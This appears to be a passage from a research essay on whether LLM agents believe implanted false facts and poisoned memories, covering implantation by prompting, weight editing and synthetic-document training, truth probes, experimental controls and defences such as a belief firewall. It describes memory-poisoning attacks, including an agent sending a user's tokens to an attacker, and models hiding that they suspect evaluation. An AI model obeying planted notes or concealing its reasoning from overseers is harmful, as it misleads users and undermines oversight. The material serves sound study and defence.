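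Coherence means that the readings fit together. If the model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should believe that the dog is to the left of the cup and disbelieve that the dog is to the right of it. A researcher can check this without knowing which statements are true, but coherent readings may not measure belief, because many other properties are just as coherent, such as whether most Westerners believe a statement.

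Uniformity means that one representation works across subjects, so a probe developed on cities also works on job candidates. Current models may lack this uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern for truth can differ even between positive and negated statements about cities.

The last requirement, use, is that the model relies on the representation to produce its output. Researchers can test this by altering the model's internal activity. If they push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, its output depended at least partly on that representation.

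Herrmann and Levinstein mostly leave open how beliefs should hold together over time. They describe models that start every conversation afresh, and expect the question to matter more for models with lasting memory, which include agents with a memory store.

A representation could meet these requirements and still not be a belief if its purpose isn't to be true. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) compares believing with imagining. You can imagine that you are the head chef at a French restaurant when you aren't, and nothing is wrong, but a belief that you are is defective simply because it is false. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text have the purpose of predicting text, so a state that represents the world falsely but predicts text well isn't defective. By this argument, such a model may have no beliefs at all. Further training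 that rewards truthful answers can give its states the additional purpose of being true, and then some of them can be beliefs.

Developers give nearly all the models behind commercial agents this further training, so on this account those agents can have beliefs. But that training usually also rewards following instructions and staying in a role. Whether an agent handles a particular note by the standard of truth may therefore depend on how the program presents it.

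A more skeptical view is that a model has no clear-cut beliefs, only tendencies that resemble belief, such as asserting a claim, calculating with it and defending it. On this view, researchers should report which of these tendencies the model shows toward a planted claim, rather than give a single verdict on whether it believes the claim. The best experiments on the subject report results in roughly this way, whether or not the researchers share the view.

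### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured what they call belief depth, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in ordinary training. They tested generality (does the model use the claim in related tasks?), robustness (does the claim survive scrutiny and argument?) and internal representation (does the claim look like a truth from inside?). They used 24 false facts in four classes:

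- **Events after the model's training data ends:** Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025.
- **Events before that date:** the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the breakaway LIV tour in 2022.
- **Subtle technical errors:** Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- **Egregious errors:** gravity follows an inverse cube law.

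For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with supporting background and consequences. They then tried to implant the fact in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways. First, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 persuasive sets of standing instructions and kept the most effective one. Second, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the model's weights so that it gives a new answer about a subject, such as 450°F instead of 350°F as the best temperature for baking a cake. Third, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the fact as true, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

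Only prompting resembles a false memory, since it leaves the weights unchanged. The resemblance is imperfect because standing instructions carry the developer's authority and aren't presented as the agent's past. A closer variant added 20 invented earlier exchanges. In eight of them, the assistant had already answered in line with the false fact. This invented history worked better than pasting only the description of the false world into the prompt, but less well than the best set of instructions.

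The tests of generality use tasks that involve the fact only indirectly. For the cake claim, the model had to write software for a smart oven, describe safety procedures for a commercial bakery, or estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Claude 4 Sonnet classified each response as consistent with the false fact or the true one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous responses.

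Prompted and trained models both used the false facts widely in these tasks, though they used egregious facts less successfully in the practical ones. Direct editing mostly failed. It often implanted one aspect of a fact without the rest, perhaps because the technique handles single associations and the researchers had to split each account into one-sentence pieces.

Scores for events after the training data ends need careful interpretation. The researchers built many of these claims by denying surprising events that really happened, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so even the unmodified model tended to favor the false version.

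A separate comparison shows why direct questions aren't enough. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained on many paraphrases of one description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on the indirect tasks.

### What happens under pressure

The robustness tests challenged the same models in three ways. In the first, an instruction told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In the second, the model had to find the errors in a text that supported the false fact. In the third, Claude 4 Sonnet debated the model for four turns, pointing out contradictions and arguing for the truth.

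Models mostly gave up false claims that came from a prompt. Even when they had just used a claim in their work, they dropped it when told to examine it, and often dropped it in debate. Claims trained into the models mostly survived, except for some of the egregious ones. Trained models often argued back, citing details from the invented world, and tried to persuade their opponent. Extending the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, to about 1,200 tokens had almost no effect on trained-in claims. The model changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

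Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting doesn't really change a model's underlying beliefs. This agrees with the result from Yu and colleagues' network, where acceptance dropped sharply after a single fact-check notice. I think the conclusion is sound for most of the 24 facts, but it doesn't carry over easily to planted memories.

A claim's robustness depends on how much counter-evidence the model has, as well as on how firmly the model believes the claim. A model that drops a prompted claim about gravity has the correct law in its weights and can recall it when told to think. The travel assistant has no such knowledge of its user's provider, so a note about the provider might survive any amount of scrutiny even if the agent believes it only weakly.

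Telling a model to distrust its training also affects the two kinds of model differently. For a prompted model, the instruction conflicts with the text that supplied the false fact, so the model may simply be obeying the newer instruction. The debate avoids this problem because the opponent argues rather than giving orders. But a model that gives way in the debate may still have believed the claim beforehand, just as a person who believes an article about a new drug may change their mind at once when a pharmacist explains what is wrong with it.

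Some trained models treated a claim as true in one setting and false in another. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It is hard to say whether this model believes the law, but an evaluator who measures tendencies can report both.

Asking a model to confess reveals less about its beliefs than it might seem. When researchers told trained models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was, early versions sometimes named the implanted fact, but they named it about as often when told that they had recently learned something true. Training had made the subject prominent, so the models brought it up whether or not they doubted it.

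### Why two probes disagree

Slocum and colleagues also used two kinds of probe, and for prompted claims the results point in opposite directions.

They trained the standard probe on the internal activity of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model as it processed 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They then applied it to pairs of statements about each implanted fact, one false and one true. An implanted claim counted as believed only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. Claims implanted by prompting and by training both scored highly, except for the most egregious ones. By this measure, a few paragraphs of persuasive text are enough to make a model represent a false claim as true.

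The adversarial probe's task was harder. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. Because the probe was trained on implanted falsehoods, it could learn any consistent difference between them and true facts. It classified the prompted falsehoods as false. Among the falsehoods trained into the model, it classified as true all the events after the end of the model's training data and three of the five events before it, but caught most of the rest.

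The two results are compatible because the probes test different things. The standard probe shows that a prompted falsehood resembles ordinary truths more than ordinary falsehoods. The adversarial probe shows that the prompted falsehood still differs from a truth in a way that is regular enough to detect on a new subject.

Herrmann and Levinstein's worry about coincidence helps explain the first result. In general-knowledge questions with no misleading context, "true" and "true according to the given text" apply to the same statements. A probe trained on those questions may have learned to detect either property, and the two differ only when somebody puts a falsehood in the prompt. We would therefore expect a high score on the standard probe whether the agent believes the text or only keeps track of what the text says.

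The adversarial result doesn't prove disbelief either. An implanted falsehood could differ from a truth for reasons unrelated to whether the model accepts it. The implanted true facts guard against this, since a probe that only detected implanting would misclassify them. But Slocum and colleagues found that one adversarial probe used internal features linked to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have relied on that difference. The link to hypothetical scenarios is more suggestive of disbelief, because we would expect it if the model treated the claims as suppositions.

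The two tests also used models of different sizes. The researchers used the small model because implanting so many facts at once took a lot of resources, and they cite evidence that belief depth stays constant or grows with model size. That evidence comes from questioning models that were trained on the claims, so it doesn't show that a larger model would represent claims from a prompt in the same way. Both probes also only read the model's internal activity. To show that the agent uses the pattern a probe detects, researchers would have to change the pattern and check whether the agent's answers change with it.

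If defenders used a standard truth probe as a lie detector, it would probably classify an agent's statements about a planted memory as honest.

### A model told to pretend

An experiment posted on an online forum in October 2025 shows how completely role-play can pass for belief. It used Llama 3.3 70B, the false claim that honey spoils quickly because of its sugar, and four measures from earlier work on trained-in beliefs:

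- a multiple-choice question that omits the correct answer
- a multiple-choice question that includes it
- an open question on the subject
- a request to compare the true and false versions and work out which is right

A model given the claim in its prompt scored badly on every measure except the multiple-choice question that left out the correct answer. The experimenter then added ten examples of a model answering as if absurd claims were true, such as that the Pacific Ocean is smaller than Lake Superior. With these examples, the prompted model scored higher on all four measures than a version trained on 10,000 documents about honey. Finally, the model scored 100% on all four when the experimenter told it to pretend that the claim was true and to answer every question accordingly.

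A model following that instruction has been told explicitly that the claim is false. If it gets a perfect score, the measures alone can't establish belief.

Asking a plain question is a useful way to test beliefs that a model already has, because the model normally answers sincerely. The test can be fooled, but so can a medical test if someone tampers with the sample, and it is still useful. The result is harder to trust when researchers try many ways of implanting a claim and keep whichever scores highest, since they may be selecting the text that best induces role-play. Slocum and colleagues' choice of the best of 20 prompts carries that risk, as does any automated search that tunes a planted memory until the agent goes along with it. Models sometimes treat even a flat statement of something implausible as a cue to play along.

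It is less clear whether scrutiny exposes a pretending model. When Slocum and colleagues tested their own version of the pretend instruction, the model scored well on an open question and a multiple-choice question, but poorly when it was also told to scrutinise its reasoning. In the forum experiment, the pretending model stayed at or near 100% even when the prompt warned that it had been trained on something false or contained the true fact. The two experiments used different claims and wording, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. In both, the model had two conflicting instructions, and the result depended on which one it followed. Failing under scrutiny is decent evidence that a model is pretending, but passing is much weaker evidence that it believes the claim.

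Training experiments distinguish belief from going along with the text more clearly. Slocum and colleagues put a notice on every synthetic document saying that it was meant to make a model believe something false. Models trained on these documents still came to believe the plausible claims, and the notice weakened belief only in the egregious ones. When the training text instead told the model to pretend that the information was true, training no longer implanted the claim effectively. So a model can learn to go along with a claim without believing it.

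### Would the model act on it if someone could get hurt?

The forum experimenter proposed a test in which going along with the claim would conflict with another of the model's goals. Developers train models to avoid harming people, so a model that is only playing along might stop if continuing would injure someone, whereas a model that believes the claim would see no danger.

The test claim was that bleach is an effective sports drink. The model instructed to pretend it believed this again scored 100% on the four standard measures. The new questions came from imaginary users who clearly intended to drink undiluted bleach. If these questions could distinguish belief from pretence, the model trained on documents about the claim would endorse the plan and the pretending model would refuse. Neither endorsed it often, but the pretending model did so more often, in 20% of cases.

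The training had probably failed to teach the model the claim. A commenter with experience of the method noted that the trained model had also scored very low on the open question and on the comparison of the two versions. The model that wrote the documents may not have fully complied, so that some of them never stated the claim clearly or later contradicted it. Slocum and colleagues found that training depends much more on consistent, direct statements of a fact than on realistic documents.

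The commenter suggested filtering the documents, or choosing a claim that is dangerous only in combination with something else. For example, a model could learn that uranium is lighter than air, and then answer a user who wants to jump off a building on a uranium board. This seems a better design, because a model may refuse to discuss drinking bleach simply because of the words, whatever it believes about sports drinks.

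Even in a well-built version, a harmful answer wouldn't rule out role-play. The experimenter saw DeepSeek's R1 model produce harmful answers in a scenario that it described as fictional in its written reasoning, so some models will evidently do harm in character.

Attacks on agents are rough tests of whether an agent will act on a false claim when doing so causes harm. The ElizaOS agent sent a user's tokens to an attacker, which a model trained to protect its user should avoid if it recognised the injected note as false. This is evidence against the agent only pretending to believe the note, but it doesn't show that the agent did believe it, since the agent may have copied the address without considering whether it was right.

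### If behaviour does the damage

A company deciding whether to release a product needs to know how often the agent sends money to the wrong place. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the agent believed the false address or merely copied it, because the money is gone either way. That is a good reason to count actions in attack studies.

The distinction is useful for predicting what an agent will do in situations that nobody has tested. An engineer who has only watched the travel assistant make bookings may want to know whether the false provider will also appear in next year's travel budget, or in advice to another agent. The error could still spread beyond bookings if the agent only goes along with its notes, because prompted models carried false facts into quite distant tasks. The belief-depth results do help to predict how an agent will respond to a challenge. When asked to think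 again, an agent with a false note but good contrary knowledge will often correct itself, while one with the falsehood in its weights usually won't.

The remedy also depends on why the agent repeats the claim. If it is only reporting a note, deleting the note should be enough. If it has drawn conclusions from the note and saved them elsewhere, those conclusions can remain after the note is deleted. If the agent treats its notes as orders, instructions saying that notes are only information may help, but they would do little if it finds the note convincing. Changing the memory store will not remove a claim trained into the model.

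### What internal activity can reveal now

The easiest way to tell whether an agent believes a claim or is only going along with the text is to read its written reasoning, where it might attribute the claim to its notes or remark that it is in a fictional scenario. This method is becoming less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards work that can help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect models' internal activity directly.

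*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for turning that activity into sentences. Two copies of a model are trained together. One writes a description of the internal activity at a given point, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. A better reconstruction means that the description contains more information about the activity. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the method and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. They checked these findings with independent methods.

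This method comes close to what a study of false memories needs. A description taken while an agent reads a planted note might mention a fact about the user, an instruction to follow or a suspicious insertion, even if the agent would give the same answer in each case. Unlike with a truth probe, the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance which difference to look for. However, the training rewards reconstruction rather than faithful explanation, so a fluent description can still be wrong.

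A simpler tool reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. If concepts such as "pretend" or "fiction" appeared while an agent repeated a planted claim, that would be a reason to suspect role-play, but their absence would do little to show that the agent believed the claim.

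Lindsey argues that improving, evaluating and deploying tools that inspect a model's internal activity becomes more urgent as written reasoning becomes harder to monitor. However, many people who run agents cannot use such tools. A developer can inspect its own models, and anyone with enough computing power can inspect an open-weight model, but a company that rents a model through an online interface normally receives only text.

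## How should an experiment separate belief change from noise?

Suppose a company books its flights through Northgate, and a researcher tests whether a planted note can make the company's travel assistant believe the company uses Calder instead. The researcher plants the note and asks which provider the company uses, and the assistant answers "Calder" in 80 of 100 runs. The note's claim may not explain all 80 answers. The assistant may react to any extra note or to the name Calder, the wording of the question may favour one answer, and the grading program may make mistakes.

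### Five versions of the same agent

The researcher should run the same agent on the same tasks with five memory stores that differ only in their added notes. The notes should match in length and format.

| Condition | Added note | What the condition measures |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | None | How often the agent names Calder anyway |
| Irrelevant memory | The user's company holds its sales meetings on Tuesdays. | The effect of having any extra note |
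| Mention | The user once asked whether Calder sells train tickets. | The effect of seeing the name |
| True memory | The user's company books its flights through Northgate. | How far the agent relies on a correct note |
| Planted memory | The user's company books its flights through Calder. | The effect of the false claim, plus the effects above |

If the agent names Calder in 80% of runs with the planted note and in 12% of runs with a note that only mentions Calder, the claim itself accounts for 68 percentage points. If the agent scores low with the planted note and also ignores the true memory, it isn't using its memory at all, so the low score doesn't show that it resists falsehoods.

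An experiment has to keep the rest of the memory store constant because the store's size affects the result. When Yang and colleagues first filled the store with ordinary conversations, planted text affected fewer later tasks in all five of their memory systems.

### How much answers change by themselves

Agents also change their answers when nothing has happened to them. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) measured this in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, using groups of eight identical agents. Each agent received one of two private briefs about how to divide a budget and filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire before and after 30 rounds of discussion. The researchers added up the absolute values of the changes in five personality traits. They ran the experiment with two budgets, one for community grants and one for retraining workers.

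| What the agents did between questionnaires | Change, community grants | Change, retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Wrote privately, with no partner | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Discussed the budget in pairs | 1.68 | 1.63 |

The agents in the first row answered the same prompt twice, so the change in their answers is only sampling noise. It disappeared at temperature zero. A measure that ignores the direction of change averages above zero whenever answers vary, so a before-and-after study without this control will always find some change.

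The second row matters even more for studies of social influence, because private writing alone produced about three quarters of the extra change that discussion produced. The remaining difference was not statistically significant for either budget. Zheng and colleagues' own control suggests that much of the drift they attribute to interaction comes from generating a long history. An experiment on agents that talk for many rounds therefore needs a control group of agents that write just as much alone.

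Starting from correct answers, as MANBENCH's shift rate does, creates a similar problem, because some of those answers may be lucky guesses. Suppose an agent knows 60 of 100 answers and guesses the other 40 from four options, getting about 70 right in total. If it took the test again without any discussion and guessed again on those 40, it would miss about 7.5 of the 70, for a shift rate of 11%. A researcher could measure this rate by asking the questions twice with no discussion in between, then subtract it from the shift rate found with discussion.

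### Asking a copy

The researcher should ask a copy of the agent the question so that the answer doesn't influence the run. Zheng and colleagues asked their agents about the budget every five rounds without changing the agents' history or memory.

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) found that agents gave a false answer more often in private than in public. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and up to three of them, the attackers, kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, the program questioned each of the remaining agents separately and hid the reply from the group. With three attackers, the other agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in only 19.7% of their public messages. Without attackers, only 0.6% of agents ended with the false answer in private.

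Questioning a copy of the agent protects the run, but the question can still affect the copy. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tracked four mood-like states, such as happiness, in the internal activity of eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Asking a model to rate a state shifted the internal reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the reading after the user's ordinary next message. Asking about the length of the model's last reply shifted it just as much. Factual beliefs may be steadier than these states, but the result is a good reason to include a measure that doesn't ask about the claim. In the travel example, the researcher can request a flight to Lisbon and see whose booking page the agent opens.

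### Wording and answer order

The wording of the question can change the result by several percentage points. Huang and colleagues reused saved discussions that included three attackers and asked the same agents different questions. When the agents were asked the original question, which called for an answer based on their knowledge and the discussion, they gave the false answer in 58.8% of cases. The rate fell to 53.1% when they were asked for their own view and rose to 61.5% when they were asked what the group had concluded.

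These questions differ in meaning as well as wording, so the gap isn't all noise, and its size depends on the model. Asking for the model's own view lowered the rate from 69.8% to 54.8% for Gemma 4 but left it almost unchanged for Mistral Small (66.4% and 66.9%). A ranking of models based on one of these questions could therefore change if the experiment used the other.

Formatting alone can greatly change a model's behaviour. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. They described the same strategic character as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. Changing the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, but the same change shifted another model's rate by only 1 point.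 Cooperation isn't a belief, so these figures don't estimate the error in a belief measure, but they show that researchers can't assume a seemingly minor change won't affect their results.

Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which the order of answer options changed models' decisions, but they don't test this themselves. Yu and colleagues always listed "accept" first, "reject" second and "uncertain" third. A simple preference for the first option can't explain their main result, since the models accepted at most 9.1% of claims when asked with no other information. But it could still sway an agent that is undecided after reading mixed evidence. Rotating the options and writing at least three versions of each question would show how much the result depends on order and wording.

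### Grading errors and missing answers

When a model grades the answers, its mistakes change the measured acceptance rate in a predictable way. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets out the formula. Let $\theta$ be the true acceptance rate, $q_1$ the share of real acceptances that the grader recognises, and $q_0$ the share of other answers that it correctly labels as not accepting. The measured rate $p$ is then:

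$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Suppose 2% of agents accept the claim, and the grader has $q_1 = 0.90$ and $q_0 = 0.95$. The measured rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true one. If people label a sample of the answers, the researcher can estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ and solve for the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds that the error bars should include the uncertainty from the human-labelled sample, which is often small.

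The sample must include answers from every condition, because the grader may make different mistakes in each. Suppose 10% of agents truly accept the Calder claim in each of two conditions, the first with an irrelevant memory and the second with a mention of Calder. The grader recognises 90% of acceptances in both. It correctly labels 99% of the other answers in the first condition but only 85% in the second, where agents often discuss Calder without endorsing the claim. The measured acceptance rates will be 9.9% and 22.5%, a difference of nearly 13 points even though the true rates are equal.

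Fiedler found a real case of this when comparing two models' accuracy on biology questions. The graders were much better at judging one model's answers than the other's. Correcting both scores with the same error rates produced a high-confidence estimate that ranked the less accurate model higher.

Regrading with a second model is a useful but weaker check. Huang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 relabel 200 private answers. It agreed with the original grader on 87.5% of them, and adjusting for the disagreements lowered the final rate of false answers with three attackers from 60.5% to 57.8%. The small change is reassuring, but two models can make the same mistake. The risk is greater when the grader is also the model running the agents. In Yang and colleagues' main experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna did both, judging whether the planted text had reached the agents' memories.

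Some answers can't be graded because the model refuses or returns something unusable. In *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation of agents competing or cooperating to survive, about three outputs per run were invalid, and the program substituted a fallback action. In a belief experiment, a fallback of "uncertain" would hide the invalid answers and lower the measured acceptance rate. The researcher should count invalid answers separately and report the acceptance rate twice, once treating them all as acceptances and once treating none as acceptances. If 60 of 100 agents accept the false memory, 30 don't and 10 give no valid answer, the acceptance rate is between 60% and 70%.

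Refusals by the fabricator need the same treatment. Yu and colleagues excluded the 13 claims for which Claude Sonnet 5 refused to write the first false article. Counting them as failures would only lower the model's acceptance rate in the fully connected network from 34.0% to about 33.2%, but the choice would matter more for a model that refused often. Refusals matter to an attacker, while a study of how readily honest agents believe false claims can reasonably exclude them.

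### Why five agents are not five observations

Yu and colleagues collected 2,700 final answers in their main test of Qwen3-8B, from five honest agents on each of 540 claims. The agents accepted the claim in 84.4% of these answers. As in the search-only test, they agreed far more often than chance would explain. All five accepted 81.7% of the claims, compared with the roughly 43% ($0.844^5$) expected if agents answered independently and all claims were equally convincing. The fifth agent's answer therefore adds very little information once a researcher knows the other four.

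Statisticians express this as a design effect, $D$, the factor by which dependence increases the variance of an average. For groups of $m$ agents whose answers have a correlation of $\rho$ within each group:

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{D}$$

With five agents, $D$ ranges from 1 if they are independent to 5 if they always agree. The overall and unanimous acceptance rates put $D$ between about 4.2 and 4.8, depending on how the agents split on the other 18.3% of claims. The 2,700 answers are therefore equivalent to about 560 to 650 independent ones, close to the number of claims.

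The error bars should treat each claim as one observation, which makes them about twice as wide. The 95% margin is then 2.8 to 3.0 points on either side of 84.4%, compared with about 1.4 points if all 2,700 answers are treated as independent.

The choice of agents or claims as the unit of analysis hardly matters for the gap between 4.1% acceptance alone and 84.4% in the network, but it matters for small differences. Letting honest agents publish their doubts as well as their acceptances lowered reach from 84.4% to 80.4%. With agents as the unit, the margin of error on that 4-point difference is about 2 points, so the effect looks clear. With claims as the unit, the margin is over 4 points if the two sets of results are independent, so the effect could be noise. Both versions used the same 540 claims, so comparing them claim by claim would probably narrow the margin, but that requires the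 result for each claim.

Answers from agents in the same group depend less on each other when the question is unrelated to what the agents discussed. Zheng and colleagues estimated a design effect of at most 1.91 for personality answers in groups of eight. They still treat each group as one observation, which is the safer rule. Under this rule, some experiments have too few observations to show much. With three runs in each of two conditions, for example, there are only 20 ways to assign the runs, so an exact two-sided test can never give a p-value below 0.10. Ye and colleagues used 30 independent runs per condition, as did *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025).

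The main analysis in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* treats each agent in each round as a separate observation. Its standard errors account for differences in noise between observations, but not for agents in the same run influencing one another, so its very small p-values probably overstate the evidence.

### Which claims to use

Beliefs about invented things are easy to trace. If an agent names Sohwa as a member of IVE, the name almost certainly came from the experiment. But these claims only test whether an agent will believe in something new, which is often reasonable. To test whether an agent will give up something it has learned, an experiment can contradict a known fact. Huang and colleagues used questions such as where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born, with Orchies as the false answer in place of Amsterdam.

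Models that know equally many facts can differ widely in how well they keep them under pressure. On one set of questions, Hy3-preview and GPT-OSS-120B each knew 85% of the answers before the discussion. With three attackers, Hy3-preview ended with the false answer on 25% of the facts it had known, and GPT-OSS-120B did so on 80%. A test that used only invented things would not have shown this difference.

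Many agent memories, such as a note about a company's travel provider, fit neither type. An experiment should include all three kinds of claim and report the results for each separately, because an average across them would depend on how many of each the researcher chose.

Screening also affects the baseline. Yu and colleagues screened their claims with Qwen3-4B, which may have favoured related models. When asked alone, the three larger Qwen models accepted 0.0–0.2% of the remaining claims, while the two Llama models accepted 5.0% and 9.1%. Other differences between the model families could also explain this gap.

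Screening can be sensible, because belief in a claim can't increase if everyone already accepts it. Huang and colleagues asked their screening model each question several times and kept only the questions for which it gave the planned false answer at most 5% of the time. The researcher should then measure the baseline again with fresh answers from the tested model, and should assign claims to conditions only after screening so that selection affects every condition equally.

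### If the agent suspects a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave differently from one that doesn't. It may not mention the suspicion, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes didn't, so reading the answers isn't enough to detect it. There is no good estimate of how much this suspicion changes acceptance of a false memory. It could lower acceptance by making the model look for a trick, or raise it by making the model treat the supplied text as the premise of an exercise.

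Agents may recognize many experiments as tests from their format. Yu and colleagues' agents see a claim in quotation marks and must choose from three lettered options, which looks much more like an exam than an ordinary request to book a flight does.

The researcher can randomly assign agents to an ordinary-looking task or an obvious test, plant the same note in both, and compare how often the agents act on it. Asking copies of the agents afterwards whether they suspected a test would show whether the two versions looked different to them. Sorting agents by their answers would be a mistake, because an agent may suspect a test after noticing that the note's claim is false, and its suspicion would then look like the cause of its resistance.

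### A proposed experiment

The most useful missing experiment would test whether a false memory can sustain a belief without the web pages that support it, which Yu and colleagues' withdrawal test left open. The design below is a proposal and has no results yet.

For each claim, the researcher gives an agent either a planted note or an irrelevant one of the same length, and lets it search either a web containing false articles or one restored to its original pages. The researcher tests all four combinations. Each agent works alone in a new session, so it can't pick up the claim from messages or earlier search results. The researcher then questions one copy of the agent and gives another copy a task to which the claim is relevant.

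| Where acceptance exceeds the level with neither source | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Only when the articles remain | The web sustains the claim, and the note adds little |
| Only when the note is present | The memory sustains the claim without supporting pages |
| With either source alone | Removing only one source will not remove the claim |
| Only with both sources | The agent may be treating its note and the articles as confirming each other |
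| Nowhere | Neither source is convincing, or the agent isn't using them |

The articles must not be too persuasive. With search alone, Qwen3-8B accepted 85.0% of the claims, so a note could add at most 15 percentage points. A small effect of the note would then reflect this ceiling more than the influence of memory. Weaker articles, or a model that accepts about half of the claims, would leave room for both the articles and the note to have an effect.

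In the last step, the researcher tests three more copies of each agent. One receives an expression of doubt with no evidence, another receives evidence against the claim, and the third receives a neutral message of the same length.

- **A change after all three messages** suggests that the agent's answers are unstable, since even a neutral message moves them.
- **A similar change after doubt and evidence, but not after the neutral message,** suggests that the agent is deferring to whoever spoke last.
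- **A change only after evidence** is what one would expect from a belief that responds to reasons.
- **No change after any message** could mean a firm belief, or obedience to an instruction to trust the memory store. Repeating the test without that instruction would help to tell them apart.

A second version should use notes that agents wrote themselves during a fabricator's campaign. Yu and colleagues told their agents to write notes of up to 300 words, summarising relevant material and mentioning its titles, so restoring the web would leave some of the false evidence in the agent's memory. Comparing these notes with a bare planted statement of the claim would show whether remembering reasons for the claim makes an agent less likely to give it up.

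The experiment could be fairly small, because each claim appears in every condition. Suppose the note makes an agent newly accept 15% of all claims and stop accepting 5%. About 150 claims would give an 80% chance of detecting that 10-point difference. Testing whether the note's effect depends on the articles would take roughly twice as many claims for a difference of the same size, which is still fewer than the 540 that already exist.

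## What keeps a false memory out, or removes the belief afterwards?

Developers can check what an agent saves, record where it came from, warn the agent, correct a claim that has already spread, or train the model to resist. Some of these measures work very well in experiments, but usually because the experiment gave them an advantage they wouldn't have against an ordinary false memory.

### Checking what is stored and where it came from

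A screening program checks each new memory and rejects suspicious ones before the system saves them. Dash and colleagues found with MPBench that filters built against prompt injection don't carry over to memory poisoning. This is probably because these filters look for instructions, and a false memory such as "The user's company books its flights through Calder" contains none. To catch it, a filter would need information about which provider the company really uses.

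An October 2026 proposal, *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, would check changes in belief instead of individual pieces of text. For each belief, the system records how strong and how uncertain it is, the evidence for it, how reliable the source is, and how easily manipulation could shift it. A language model turns each incoming message into a proposed change to these records. A "cognitive firewall" then limits or blocks any large change that rests on weak evidence and exploits an easily manipulated belief.

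The proposal treats agreement among agents with the same suspicion. If $b^t$ is an agent's belief at step $t$ and $S$ is the incoming message, the new belief is:

$$b^{t+1} = \mathcal{O}(b^t, S) + \gamma\,\lambda\,\nabla_b \log P_{\text{social}}(b^t)$$

The first term is the change that the message itself justifies. The second term pulls the belief towards the group's consensus, $P_{\text{social}}$, with strength $\lambda$. The factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and falls when the sources are not independent, the evidence is thin, the agents seem to be coordinating, or the agreement is confined to one cluster. At $\gamma = 0$, agreement has no effect, which is the right result for a case like the invented Xiaomi wristband. But the system can set $\gamma$ correctly only if it can trace all three articles to the one fabricator, and current agents mostly lack the records to do this.

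The researchers tested part of this design in a small prototype. They ran a GPT-4o-mini agent on 400 cases, each with a legitimate task, some normal tools, one attack tool and an untrusted note in memory.

| Defence | Attack tool still used | Normal tools allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.50% | 100% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 4.25% | 100% |
| List of forbidden keywords | 4.25% | 45.19% |
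| Model checks its own choice | 3.50% | 100% |
| List of trusted tools | 0% | 100% |
| Belief records with firewall | 0% | 100% |

The firewall stopped every attack, but so did a plain list of trusted tools. Without a defense, the agent had chosen the attack tool in only 26 cases, so there were few successful attacks to prevent. A developer can easily list the tools an agent may use, but couldn't make a similar list of every true thing a user might tell it.

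A second test gives a better idea of how often the firewall blocks harmless requests. It measured unsafe answers rather than false memories, using 1,013 deceptive requests to a model that handles both images and text. Without a defence, 67.92% of the answers were unsafe. Using only a language model to judge the proposed belief changes cut this to 3.65% but also blocked 25 of 100 harmless requests. The full firewall left 8.19% of the answers unsafe but blocked only one harmless request.

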